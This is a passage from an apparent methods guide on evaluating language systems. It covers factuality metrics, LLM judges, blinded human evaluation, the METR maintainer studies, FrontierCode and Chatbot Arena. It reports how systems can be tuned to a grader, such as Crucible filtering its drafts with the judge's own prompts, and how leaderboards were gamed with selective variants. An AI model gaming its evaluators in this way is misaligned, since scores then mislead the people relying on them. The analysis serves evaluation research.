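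Other fixes combine the two approaches. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights claims by their place in a pyramid of gold facts, for both precision and recall. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes the required facts from outside sources and weights them by relevance and salience. Both methods should reduce how much padding raises a score, although the scores then depend on which facts the people setting the weights consider important.

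### Writing for the model that checks

Padding an answer does little to raise its score against a list of required facts, or nuggets, but a system can be designed to match the list. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report writer called Crucible to test how well this could work. Crucible predicts which nuggets a report should contain, searches for passages that cover them and writes a sentence for each. The test used 19 report requests with nuggets that people had written without help from a language model. The same Llama model wrote and graded the reports.

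One variant of Crucible ran the grader's own prompts on its draft sentences and discarded the sentences that failed. This raised the share of citations that supported their sentences by 18% to 20%. Another variant received the real nuggets instead of guessing them, and the share of nuggets it covered rose by 44% to 59%. A variant with both advantages scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures. When the researchers compared one of its reports with an ordinary Crucible report, they couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts.

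An honest system wouldn't have the real nuggets, so 0.99 is an upper limit. But Crucible sometimes guessed a nugget exactly, and guessing should be easier when a language model also drafts the official list.

Filtering with the grader's prompt is more realistic and can improve a report, but it makes the measurement less useful. One of the researchers found the filtered report's citations more trustworthy. In one TREC task in 2025, the filter raised automatic citation scores from 0.83 to 0.99, and every approach that used it scored at least 0.97, so the automatic scores no longer distinguished them. In another task, where people checked the citations, the team's systems scored between 0.59 and 0.80. Because the tasks differ, the gap between these figures doesn't show how much the filter inflated the scores.

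Dietz and colleagues recommend hidden nuggets, several different prompts and a judge that developers can't use. Automatic summary checkers also need to be tested with phrases that add no facts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) proposes adding "the document discusses" to a summary, which shouldn't raise its score.

### Agreement with human checks

Automatic checks usually agree with people more on how systems rank overall than on single answers. Pradeep and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They compared fully automatic scores for 45 systems with scores based on human-edited nuggets and human marking. The rankings from the two sets of scores had a τ of 0.89, so about 94% of pairs were in the same order. Within a single question, the average τ was 0.49,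 or about 75% of pairs.

When people edited the nuggets and the model only marked the answers, agreement on single questions rose to 0.66. Editing took an assessor about an hour per question, while writing the nuggets from scratch took two and a half. Editing is probably worth the time for a developer who wants to know why a system failed on a particular question.

High agreement on rankings may not last once systems start using the judge. Dietz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an automatic judge of document relevance. Its τ with human rankings was 0.89 for conventional search systems but 0.63 for systems that had used the judge to reorder their results, and 0.38 among the top ten.

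A small average error can also hide many wrong decisions about individual claims. Min and colleagues report that their automatic version of FActScore comes within two points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three models. One was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. A second was off by 0.8 for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT. Both ranked the three models correctly. The second version judged individual claims better, but it had the larger error for two of the models because its mistakes were mostly in the same direction and didn't cancel out.

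On harder material, agreement about single claims is modest. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model agreed on 69% of 80 claims about whether the cited sources fully supported them. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. The model's count of supported claims was therefore about 22 points too high by the researchers' standard. (In the TREC study the model was slightly stricter than the human assessors, so the direction of the error isn't constant.)

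People don't always agree with each other either. Min and colleagues' annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of claims in biographies. For scientific claims in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), two people agreed 72% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30. VeriScore agreed with people almost as often, 69% of the time with a kappa of 0.27, but the annotators relied mainly on search results that VeriScore had found, which probably increased their agreement with it.

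*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that models with fact-checking tools chose the more accurate of two long answers more often than human annotators did, so human labels aren't necessarily better than a model's.

### When the same model family writes and judges

Studies disagree on whether model judges favour answers from their own model family, and the result seems to depend largely on what the judge has to decide. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges placed the same answers, which is enough to change the winner when the answers are close.

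Results are mixed when the criteria are more specific. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models' answers to health questions, and that the small Gemma-4B overrated its own by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own answers or those of other Llama models. Bias was comparatively low for criteria that are easy to verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction.

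*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when two recent models, Sonnet 5 and 5.6 Luna, graded answers against a fixed list of criteria. Both gave Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher marks, and the gap was larger when Luna was the judge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study that found self-preference when the judge was prompted to assess style but not when it was prompted to assess facts.

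Checking one claim against one passage therefore leaves less room for favouritism than ranking whole answers. But the writer and the judge may still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. TriQua used judges from two model families for this reason. If the two judges give different rankings, people should check a sample of the claims they disagree on and some they agree on, since the judges can both be wrong.

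## Running a blinded human evaluation

Researchers usually settle disputes about a scorer by having people read the outputs. A human evaluation has the same parts as a benchmark, though, and its inputs, criteria or way of adding up results can also favour one system. Blinding, which means hiding from the judges which system produced each output, removes only one source of favouritism. A sound evaluation has eight steps:

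1. Draw the sample. Choose inputs at random before looking at any outputs, and avoid inputs that a developer used to adjust a system.
2. Pool and shuffle the outputs. Run every system on the same inputs, merge identical outputs so that judges label each one only once, and put the rest in random order.
3. Hide the origin. Remove system names, confidence values and any formatting that only one system uses.
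4. Write the criteria. Settle likely borderline cases with examples, and decide which comparison matters most.
5. Train the judges on outputs from outside the sample, and check that they apply the criteria as intended.
6. Have at least two people judge each output without seeing each other's labels.
7. Resolve disputes by a rule chosen beforehand, such as a third judge's decision. Keep the original labels, because agreement after discussion doesn't show how clear the criteria were.
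8. Report counts as well as percentages, for each system and each label.

### How CompactIE's developers did it

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues followed most of these steps when they checked CompactIE and five other extractors by hand. They drew the 100 validation sentences at random, and the six systems produced 1,410 triples from them. Each of the two graduate students labeled every triple for correctness and compactness. A triple was correct if the sentence asserted it and it captured the sentence's meaning. At half a minute per triple, this would take each student about 12 hours.

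The test set would have been a better source of sentences. OpenIE6's developers had used CaRB's validation sentences to choose between versions of their extractor, which may have given it a slight advantage. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also studied CompactIE's mistakes on 50 validation sentences. If they did this before finishing the system, CompactIE may have had an advantage too.

The paper reports one count per system and doesn't explain how two students' labels were combined. Their reported agreement on correctness (a kappa of 0.68) implies that they disagreed on roughly 13% of the triples, or nearly 190. Counting only the triples that both students accepted would therefore give a much lower total than counting those that at least one accepted.

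Repeated facts probably inflate MinIE's count the most, because MinIE outputs the same fact in several forms and produced 374 of the 1,410 triples, more than any other system. If the students had also marked which correct triples repeated a fact, the paper could have reported how many distinct facts each system found.

The main results include the counts behind each percentage, such as 84 correct triples out of 171 for NestIE, so readers can check the arithmetic. The analysis of CompactIE's mistakes gives only percentages (49.29%, 28.17%, 11.26%, 7.04% and "less than 4.22%"). These fit 35, 20, 8, 5 and 3 mistakes out of 71, which is too small a sample to justify two decimal places.

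### What blinding leaves untouched

The students counted a triple as compact if none of its slots was longer than ten words, contained a conjunction or could be a separate triple. CompactIE is likely to meet this definition because it can't represent a conjunction inside a slot and it learned from short triples. Even if the students applied the definition perfectly, they could still be measuring how well each system achieved CompactIE's goal.

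The definition also rejects some triples that are as short as they should be. For example, (Talks; resumed; between USA and China) doesn't count as compact because it contains "and".

Compactness is still reasonable to measure, since Fatahi Bayat and colleagues wanted short triples for knowledge bases and published their definition. The measure doesn't favour CompactIE alone, because the older NestIE had an even higher share of compact triples. Readers who don't need short triples can use only the correctness labels.

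The students agreed more often on compactness than on correctness, probably because two of the three compactness tests only require counting words and spotting conjunctions. High agreement shows that judges understood a criterion the same way, but a clear criterion can still be unfair. It is safer to have future users of the output write the criteria, or at least someone who didn't build any of the systems. When a criterion contains an arbitrary number, such as the ten-word limit, a program can recalculate the results with limits of eight and twelve words to show whether the choice matters.

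### Can judges recognise a system by its style?

Annotators can recognise some systems from their output even when the names are hidden. For example, NestIE splits "2 million people died of AIDS" into two linked triples, (2 million people; died), labelled T1, and (T1; of; AIDS). This format is easy to recognise after a few examples. MinIE's repetitions are also distinctive if its triples appear together. Length is a weaker clue, because the neural systems' slots differ by only about one word on average.

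Recognising a system's style biases a judge only if the judge also has a reason to favour it. If the two students knew that the project was about short triples, they could have guessed that many of the short ones came from the new system. Judges from outside the research group, who don't know the purpose of the study, are less likely to guess this. Shuffling single triples, instead of showing each system's output as a block, also makes a system's style harder to notice.

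Researchers can test the blinding by asking judges at the end to guess the source of some outputs. If there are two equally common sources, more than 60 correct guesses out of 100 would be unlikely to happen by chance. Judges may assume that the better output comes from the newer system, so that many correct guesses wouldn't prove that the labels were biased. But it would be a good reason to have a second group of judges, with no connection to the project, label part of the sample.

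Editing outputs to hide their source can change what the judges evaluate. If researchers replaced "T1" in NestIE's output with the words of the first triple, the output would be less recognisable but also easier to understand than what a user would receive.

### Labels, preferences and error marks

In CaRB, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared ClausIE and PropS by pairwise preference instead of correctness labels. They showed the two outputs in random order, took the majority opinion of four workers on each sentence, and counted an equal split as a tie. ClausIE won 69 sentences to PropS's 15, and would still have led if all 16 ties had gone to PropS.

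Bhardwaj and colleagues chose ClausIE and PropS because CaRB and OIE2016 ranked them differently, which is an efficient use of human judges. But the test checked only one of the ten possible pairs among the five systems CaRB had scored. Neither system is neural, so the result can't show whether CaRB ranks neural extractors correctly.

The test also doesn't show why ClausIE won. Workers may have preferred it because it found more facts, made fewer mistakes or wrote tidier triples. Their training in CaRB's annotation rules may also have led them to favour triples that follow those rules.

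Error marking, in which judges record what is wrong with each output, is the third common method. The table compares the three.

| | Correctness labels | Pairwise preference | Error marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Is this output right? | Which of these two is better? | What is wrong with this output? |
| Result | Precision and yield | How often each system wins | Number of faults of each kind |
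| Main weakness | Ignores omissions, and repetitions unless judges mark them | Shows neither how good the outputs are nor why one won | Slow, and limited by the list of faults |
| "I ate an apple and an orange" in one triple | Correct | Depends on the judge's taste | Two facts merged |

Correctness labels are the best default for facts that are either right or wrong, because readers can use them to calculate what a user would receive. Marking errors on a sample of the rejected outputs then shows developers what to fix. Preference judgments suit outputs that don't divide into right and wrong parts, such as the style of a summary, but each judge decides privately what "better" means, so a system can win by appealing to tastes that have little to do with the task.

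### Maintainers reviewing AI-written patches

Software projects already have expert judges in their maintainers, who read each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it. Maintainers consider many things that a benchmark's tests don't check, such as whether other programmers can understand the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches for five kinds of fault and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four had inadequate test coverage, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, two had other code quality problems, and one didn't work properly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes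 to fix each of the four.

The people who marked errors in that study didn't maintain the projects and weren't blinded. METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), improved on both points. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they didn't know which patches were human-written.

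The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. This shows how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, which METR could not have learned from AI patches alone. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the models' test scores, and about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

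The correction is rough because the baseline comes from only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Because several models had attempted the same problem, each maintainer saw some problems more than once. METR scheduled the reviews in waves, with each problem at most once per wave, and found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later waves. An OpenIE evaluation could use the same check, since its judges read several systems' triples for every sentence.

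METR doesn't claim its blinding was perfect. AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and maintainers may have remembered human patches that were already part of their projects. If they treated those patches leniently as a result, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low. But they still rejected about a third of the human patches, so any leniency was limited.

METR also made two choices that helped the AI patches. It asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four passing patches had in the earlier study, and it removed stray debugging files before the review. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The study therefore measures the quality of first drafts, not what the same models could do with feedback.

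### Turning maintainers' judgement into a benchmark

Expert review is too slow to repeat for every new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, tried to collect the experts' judgement in advance. Maintainers write tasks based on their own projects, together with the criteria for merging a solution. Tests, other programs and a language model then apply the criteria. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Any other patch receives a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

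Task writers also try to break their own criteria. They submit a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, which should fail, and an unusual but valid one, which should pass. They then write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out as intended.

One published task shows how much depends on the maintainer's view. The model must send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the same output. Users would see the same text either way, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to the function could separate the lines. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a tidier version later.

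Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds tasks from more projects, larger changes and 43% more blockers. Some of the blockers check thoroughness, such as whether the model fixed a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on the new version, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to sixth of the eight models listed, so Cognition probably didn't design the new version to favour its own model. The drop doesn't show that SWE-2 had been tuned to version 1.1, because the tasks changed as well as the criteria, and Kimi K3 fell just as far.

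No maintainer reads the patches that FrontierCode scores, so the scores only predict what a maintainer would decide. A direct check would be to have maintainers review a sample of the patches blind and compare their decisions with the scores. The human-written changes that the projects originally merged would be a useful control. Cognition reports that its reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of the tasks, so some of the merged changes might fail the criteria. METR's maintainers similarly rejected patches that their projects had accepted.

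### Winning votes without giving better answers

Human judges can also be gamed, and the best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. The evaluation is blinded and uses real questions, but its judges get no written criteria or training.

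In April 2025, Meta did well on the LMArena leaderboard with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The version that Meta released to the public ranked well behind the leading models, as AiNews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports.

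The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't measure how many votes were due to length and emoticons. To measure that, researchers could show judges the same content in plain and decorated forms. Still, hiding the models' names didn't prevent a developer from adapting a model to voters' tastes.

Developers can also gain points by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best score. This rewards luck, just as keeping the best checkpoint does. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. To show the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

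LMArena disputes the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so there is no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher score benefits even when the difference is random.

LMArena has a stronger case against the simulation Singh and colleagues used to estimate the gain. The result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which they chose themselves. Their paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

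The size of the lucky gain depends mostly on the number of votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, and with margins that wide, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes shrink both the margins and the gain, and fresh votes after the release gradually remove the rest of the gain. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes were in.

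If voters favour long, decorated answers for their own sake, a developer who tests 27 variants will tend to pick one that writes them, and new votes won't remove its lead. LMArena argues that testing variants helps developers find their best model, as a good benchmark should, but this holds only if votes reflect what users need.

Developers can also train on the leaderboard's questions. Singh and colleagues trained one model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes. Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* doesn't make this distinction and cites the result as evidence that such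 training can double Arena scores.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to about three private variants at a time. A research group can apply the same principle to its own human evaluation by choosing which version of its system to enter before judging starts and reporting results for every version the judges saw.

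## Measuring agreement between judges and the uncertainty of the result

Two people who judge the same outputs rarely agree on all of them, and agreement statistics describe how much the result depends on the judges. A different sample of sentences would also change the result somewhat, and confidence intervals describe by how much.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose judges A and B each label the same 100 triples.

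| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 70 | 7 | 77 |
| A: wrong | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of triples that get the same label from both judges, here 88%. Some of this would happen by chance. If A accepted 77% of triples at random and B accepted 75%, they would both accept 57.75% (0.77 × 0.75) and both reject 5.75% (0.23 × 0.25), so they would agree on 63.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

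κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.67

The same raw agreement can produce very different kappa values. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners labeled 60 eyes "yes" or "no" and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. They agreed on "yes" 52 times and on "no" once, and kappa was 0.18. When the paper changed the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" but kept the seven disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

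If both judges accept the same share p of items and disagree on a share d, the formula becomes κ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)). With 88% raw agreement, it gives:

| Share accepted by each judge | 50% | 75% | 90% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Kappa therefore tends to fall as the systems being tested improve. In the CompactIE evaluation, the judges accepted 49% of NestIE's triples and 90% of IMoJIE's. If they disagreed on 13% of each system's triples, kappa would be about 0.74 for NestIE and 0.27 for IMoJIE.

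A low kappa can still point to a real problem. In the original eye data, the examiners agreed on "no" for only one eye, while seven other eyes got a "no" from just one examiner. This is a good reason to distrust the labels for the "no" cases.

### When another statistic serves better

Cohen's kappa requires exactly two judges, who must both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more judges, missing labels and graded scales, where it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

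*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two judges label every item. The two measures are only approximately equivalent, because kappa uses each judge's own acceptance rate and alpha pools the judges' rates. Suppose one judge finds a fault in 8 of 50 sentences, and the other finds a fault in the same 8 and in 17 more. Kappa is then 0.32 and alpha is 0.24.

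Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share accepted. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this estimate cannot exceed 0.5. AC1 is 0.86 for the original eye data and 0.77 for the balanced version, so it doesn't fall sharply when one label dominates.

But AC1 can be far too high. If two judges ignore the outputs and each accept 95% at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa is then zero, as it should be, but AC1 is about 0.90. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa in small, lopsided samples, but it also cites a warning that AC1 can't simply replace kappa, because the two use different models of chance. AC1 suits a study of how often another judge would repeat the labels, but it is a poor choice for showing that judges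 can find rare errors.

Kappa also stops being useful when raters give nearly every item the same score. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for raters who agreed on 13 of 14 models, and also for a question on which they agreed on all 14. The second value can't be right, because when raters fully agree, kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero) if every model got the same score and 1 if the scores varied.

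The safest practice is to publish the whole two-by-two table, from which readers can calculate any of these statistics. Otherwise, a paper can report several of them, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does with raw agreement, kappa and alpha. Verbal labels for kappa values add little. On a common scale, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial", but according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, even the scale's inventors acknowledged that its boundaries were arbitrary.

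### Comparing what the OpenIE studies reported

The OpenIE studies report agreement in four different ways. The table converts the figures where possible.

| Study and task | Reported figure | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompactIE: is the triple correct? | Kappa 0.68 | About 87% | 0.68 |
| CompactIE: is the triple compact? | Kappa 0.83 | About 93% | 0.83 |
| OpenIE6: is the triple correct? | Raw agreement 93.46% | 93.46% | About 0.8 |
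| BenchIE: list the facts | Average recall 0.79 | None | None |
| CaRB: write the triples | F1 of 83 | None | None |

For CompactIE, the judges found 70% of triples correct and 74% of the correct ones compact, and the conversion uses these shares. For OpenIE6, the two judges accepted 353 of 465 triples (76%) after settling their disputes. With 6.54% disagreement, kappa is 1 − 0.0654 / (2 × 0.76 × 0.24) = 0.82, though it could be from 0.80 to 0.84 depending on how they settled the disputes.

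(No whole number of agreements out of 465 gives 93.46%. Kolluru and colleagues must have used another total, perhaps after merging identical triples, but this hardly affects the estimate.)

So OpenIE6's judges probably did agree more than CompactIE's about correctness, but the gap between 0.82 and 0.68 is smaller than the one between 93 and 68. They also had some advantages, since both co-wrote the OpenIE6 paper and they judged two closely related systems, while CompactIE's judges had six systems that write triples in quite different ways.

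Kappa doesn't suit BenchIE and CaRB, because their annotators wrote lists instead of labelling a fixed set of triples. Kappa requires the number of triples that both annotators left out, which can't be counted here. F1 doesn't use that number. If a facts appear on both lists, b only on the first and c only on the second, then F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c). *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* treats F1's omission of these shared negatives as a fundamental difference from other agreement statistics.

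In listing tasks, F1 and kappa differ less than they seem to. Suppose two annotators share 79 facts and each lists 21 that the other lacks, so F1 is 0.79. If both left out 1,000 other candidate facts, kappa is 0.77, and with 10,000 it is 0.79. F1 therefore behaves more like kappa than like raw agreement.

Gashteovski and colleagues calculated what share of each annotator's facts the other had covered, and averaged the two figures to get 0.79. About one fact in five was missing from the other annotator's list or had no wording in common with it. They found that most disagreements were about which words were optional. These disagreements seldom affect the 0.79, because one matching wording is enough to cover a fact.

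CaRB's figure of 83 comes from two of its authors, who annotated 50 sentences independently. It doesn't show that they agreed more than BenchIE's annotators, because such figures depend heavily on the matching rule. The developers of OIE2016 reported an F1 of 95.8 between their gold set and an expert's annotation, counting triples as equal if their grammatical heads matched. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the same gold set with their own expert annotation by counting shared words, and got about 60. They attribute the gap to the matching rules, though the experts were also different people.

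### Kappas that don't fit the counts

Lamarche and Langlais report kappas of 0.62 to 0.68 for the two researchers who checked the annotations of BenchIE and BenchIE-FL. But according to their table, one checker found non-minimal triples in 3 of 25 BenchIE-FL sentences and the other in 16. Across all 50 sentences from the two benchmarks, the totals are 8 and 25. The checkers must therefore have disagreed on at least 17 sentences, so kappa can't exceed 0.32.

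The printed counts set a similar limit for the other two criteria. The table's two middle columns may have been swapped, as discussed in an earlier section, and the last column below gives the limits if they were.

| Criterion | Reported kappa | Highest possible, as printed | Highest possible, columns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts covered | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Triples minimal | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
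| Relations complete | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

If the columns were swapped, the 3 and the 16 would be one checker's counts for the two benchmarks, rather than two checkers' counts for the same benchmark. The first kappa would then be possible. The other two would still be too high to be possible, but only by 0.08 and 0.03 instead of about 0.35.

Another possible explanation for the last two rows is that Lamarche and Langlais calculated kappa over facts instead of sentences, since the checkers marked individual facts for these criteria. That could explain the small excess that remains in both rows after the swap, but the printed counts for minimality would still be implausible. To reach 0.68, the checkers would need to have marked about 22 of the same facts in no more than eight sentences, which have about five facts each. It also can't explain the first row, because whether all the facts are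 covered is a judgement about a whole sentence. The kappas therefore make it more likely that the columns are mislabelled.

A kappa near 0.65 from 50 sentences has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the differences between the three criteria are too small to distinguish from chance.

### How much a precision figure could change

The simplest 95% confidence interval for a precision p measured on n triples is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Applied to two of the systems in CompactIE's human evaluation, it gives:

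| System | Correct triples | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompactIE | 175 of 231 | 75.8% | 70.2% to 81.3% |
| OpenIE6 | 210 of 269 | 78.1% | 73.1% to 83.0% |

OpenIE6 leads by 2.3 points. The margin of error on the difference, calculated from the sum of the two squared standard errors, is 7.4 points, so OpenIE6 could be almost 10 points better or about 5 points worse. The systems may differ in precision, but this evaluation is too small to show which is better. Reducing the margin to 2.3 points would take about ten times as many sentences.

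The interval also leaves out disagreement between the judges. If they disagreed on 13% of OpenIE6's triples, about 35 were in dispute, and deciding six of those the other way would have erased the lead.

A small sample is enough to show which system judges prefer when the difference is large. In CaRB's comparison of ClausIE and PropS, crowd workers preferred ClausIE on 69 of the 84 sentences where the judgment was not a tie. The 95% interval for that share is about 73% to 89%, well above 50%.

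### Why to resample sentences

The formula assumes that each triple is independent evidence, but an extractor that misreads a sentence often gets several triples wrong at once. In an extreme case, an extractor produces three triples for each of 100 sentences, and the three are always all right or all wrong. If 75% are right, the formula applied to 300 triples gives a margin of 4.9 points. There are only 100 independent results, so the margin should be 8.5 points.

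A second fault has the opposite effect and can make the formula overstate the uncertainty of the difference between two systems. Both systems read the same sentences, and a difficult sentence is likely to cause errors in both. These shared errors partly cancel out when the systems are compared.

Resampling sentences, a form of the bootstrap, takes care of both:

1. From the 100 sentences, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
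2. For each draw of a sentence, take all the labelled triples that both systems extracted from it.
3. Calculate each system's precision and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Resampling individual triples would break up the groups and repeat the error of the simple formula. The same draws can also give intervals for kappa, F1 or the number of correct triples, for which simple formulas are awkward or unreliable.

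The interval for yield depends on how much the gap between two systems varies from sentence to sentence, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues don't report that variation. OpenIE6 had 35 more correct triples than CompactIE. If the gap per sentence has a standard deviation of 1.5 triples, the margin on the total is about 29 and the lead is reliable, but with a standard deviation of 2, the margin is about 39, which is too wide to be sure of the lead. If the labels for each sentence were published, anyone could calculate the interval in a few minutes.

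### What agreement cannot prove

Independent mistakes by judges make systems look more alike. If a judge mislabels a share e of all triples at random, the measured difference in precision is on average the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. Two judges who each mislabel 7% will disagree on about 13% of triples, as CompactIE's students did. At that error rate, a true gap of 10 points will look like 8.6, so the better system still scores higher on average.

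A shared bias is more dangerous because it can reverse the order without lowering agreement. If both judges reject every triple with an unsplit conjunction, they will agree perfectly, and an extractor that never splits will lose points for true statements. James points out that agreement measures reliability (whether judges apply a scheme consistently), not validity (whether the scheme measures what it should). He adds that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a bias, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing judges towards superficial decisions.

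An independent judge can help detect a bias that developers share. If two developers agree with each other on 93% of triples, but each agrees with the independent judge on only 80%, the developers probably share an understanding of the task that the written criteria don't convey. Reading the disputed triples should reveal what it is. Some disputes will remain because the sentence is ambiguous, and in those cases the lower agreement is accurate.

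### Replacing human judges with a language model

Recent tests evaluate whether a model can replace a person by checking if it does about as well as one more human judge would. The model's agreement with the majority label doesn't show this, because individual people don't always agree with the majority either.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) requires at least three human judges and recommends 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one judge at a time and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining judges. The model can do slightly worse than the person and still win, because it is cheaper. It may replace the human judges if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

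Suppose the human agrees better on 8 of 100 items, the model on 6, and they tie on the rest. The human leads by 2 points, with an upper 95% limit of about 8. If the researchers decided beforehand to tolerate a lead of up to 10 points, the model wins this comparison before the correction. In the paper's experiments, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets, but six models and four ways of prompting were tried on each dataset, which made it more likely that at least one would pass.

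The test needs the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement but still needs at least three human labels per item. It draws items with replacement, picks three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and recalculates alpha. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%, with 95% confidence. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.68, alpha must stay above about 0.65 after the replacement.

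Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%, and in 95 when each used its best prompting technique. Results depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence about another. About 100 items were often enough. Anyone who tries several prompts should run the final test on fresh items, because the best prompt may have done best partly by luck.

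The human evaluations of CompactIE and OpenIE6 had only two judges each, so neither test could use their labels without a third judge. CaRB's comparison of ClausIE and PropS fits the newer test well because it has four opinions on each of 100 sentences. In that test, a model would read both systems' outputs and choose ClausIE, PropS or a tie.

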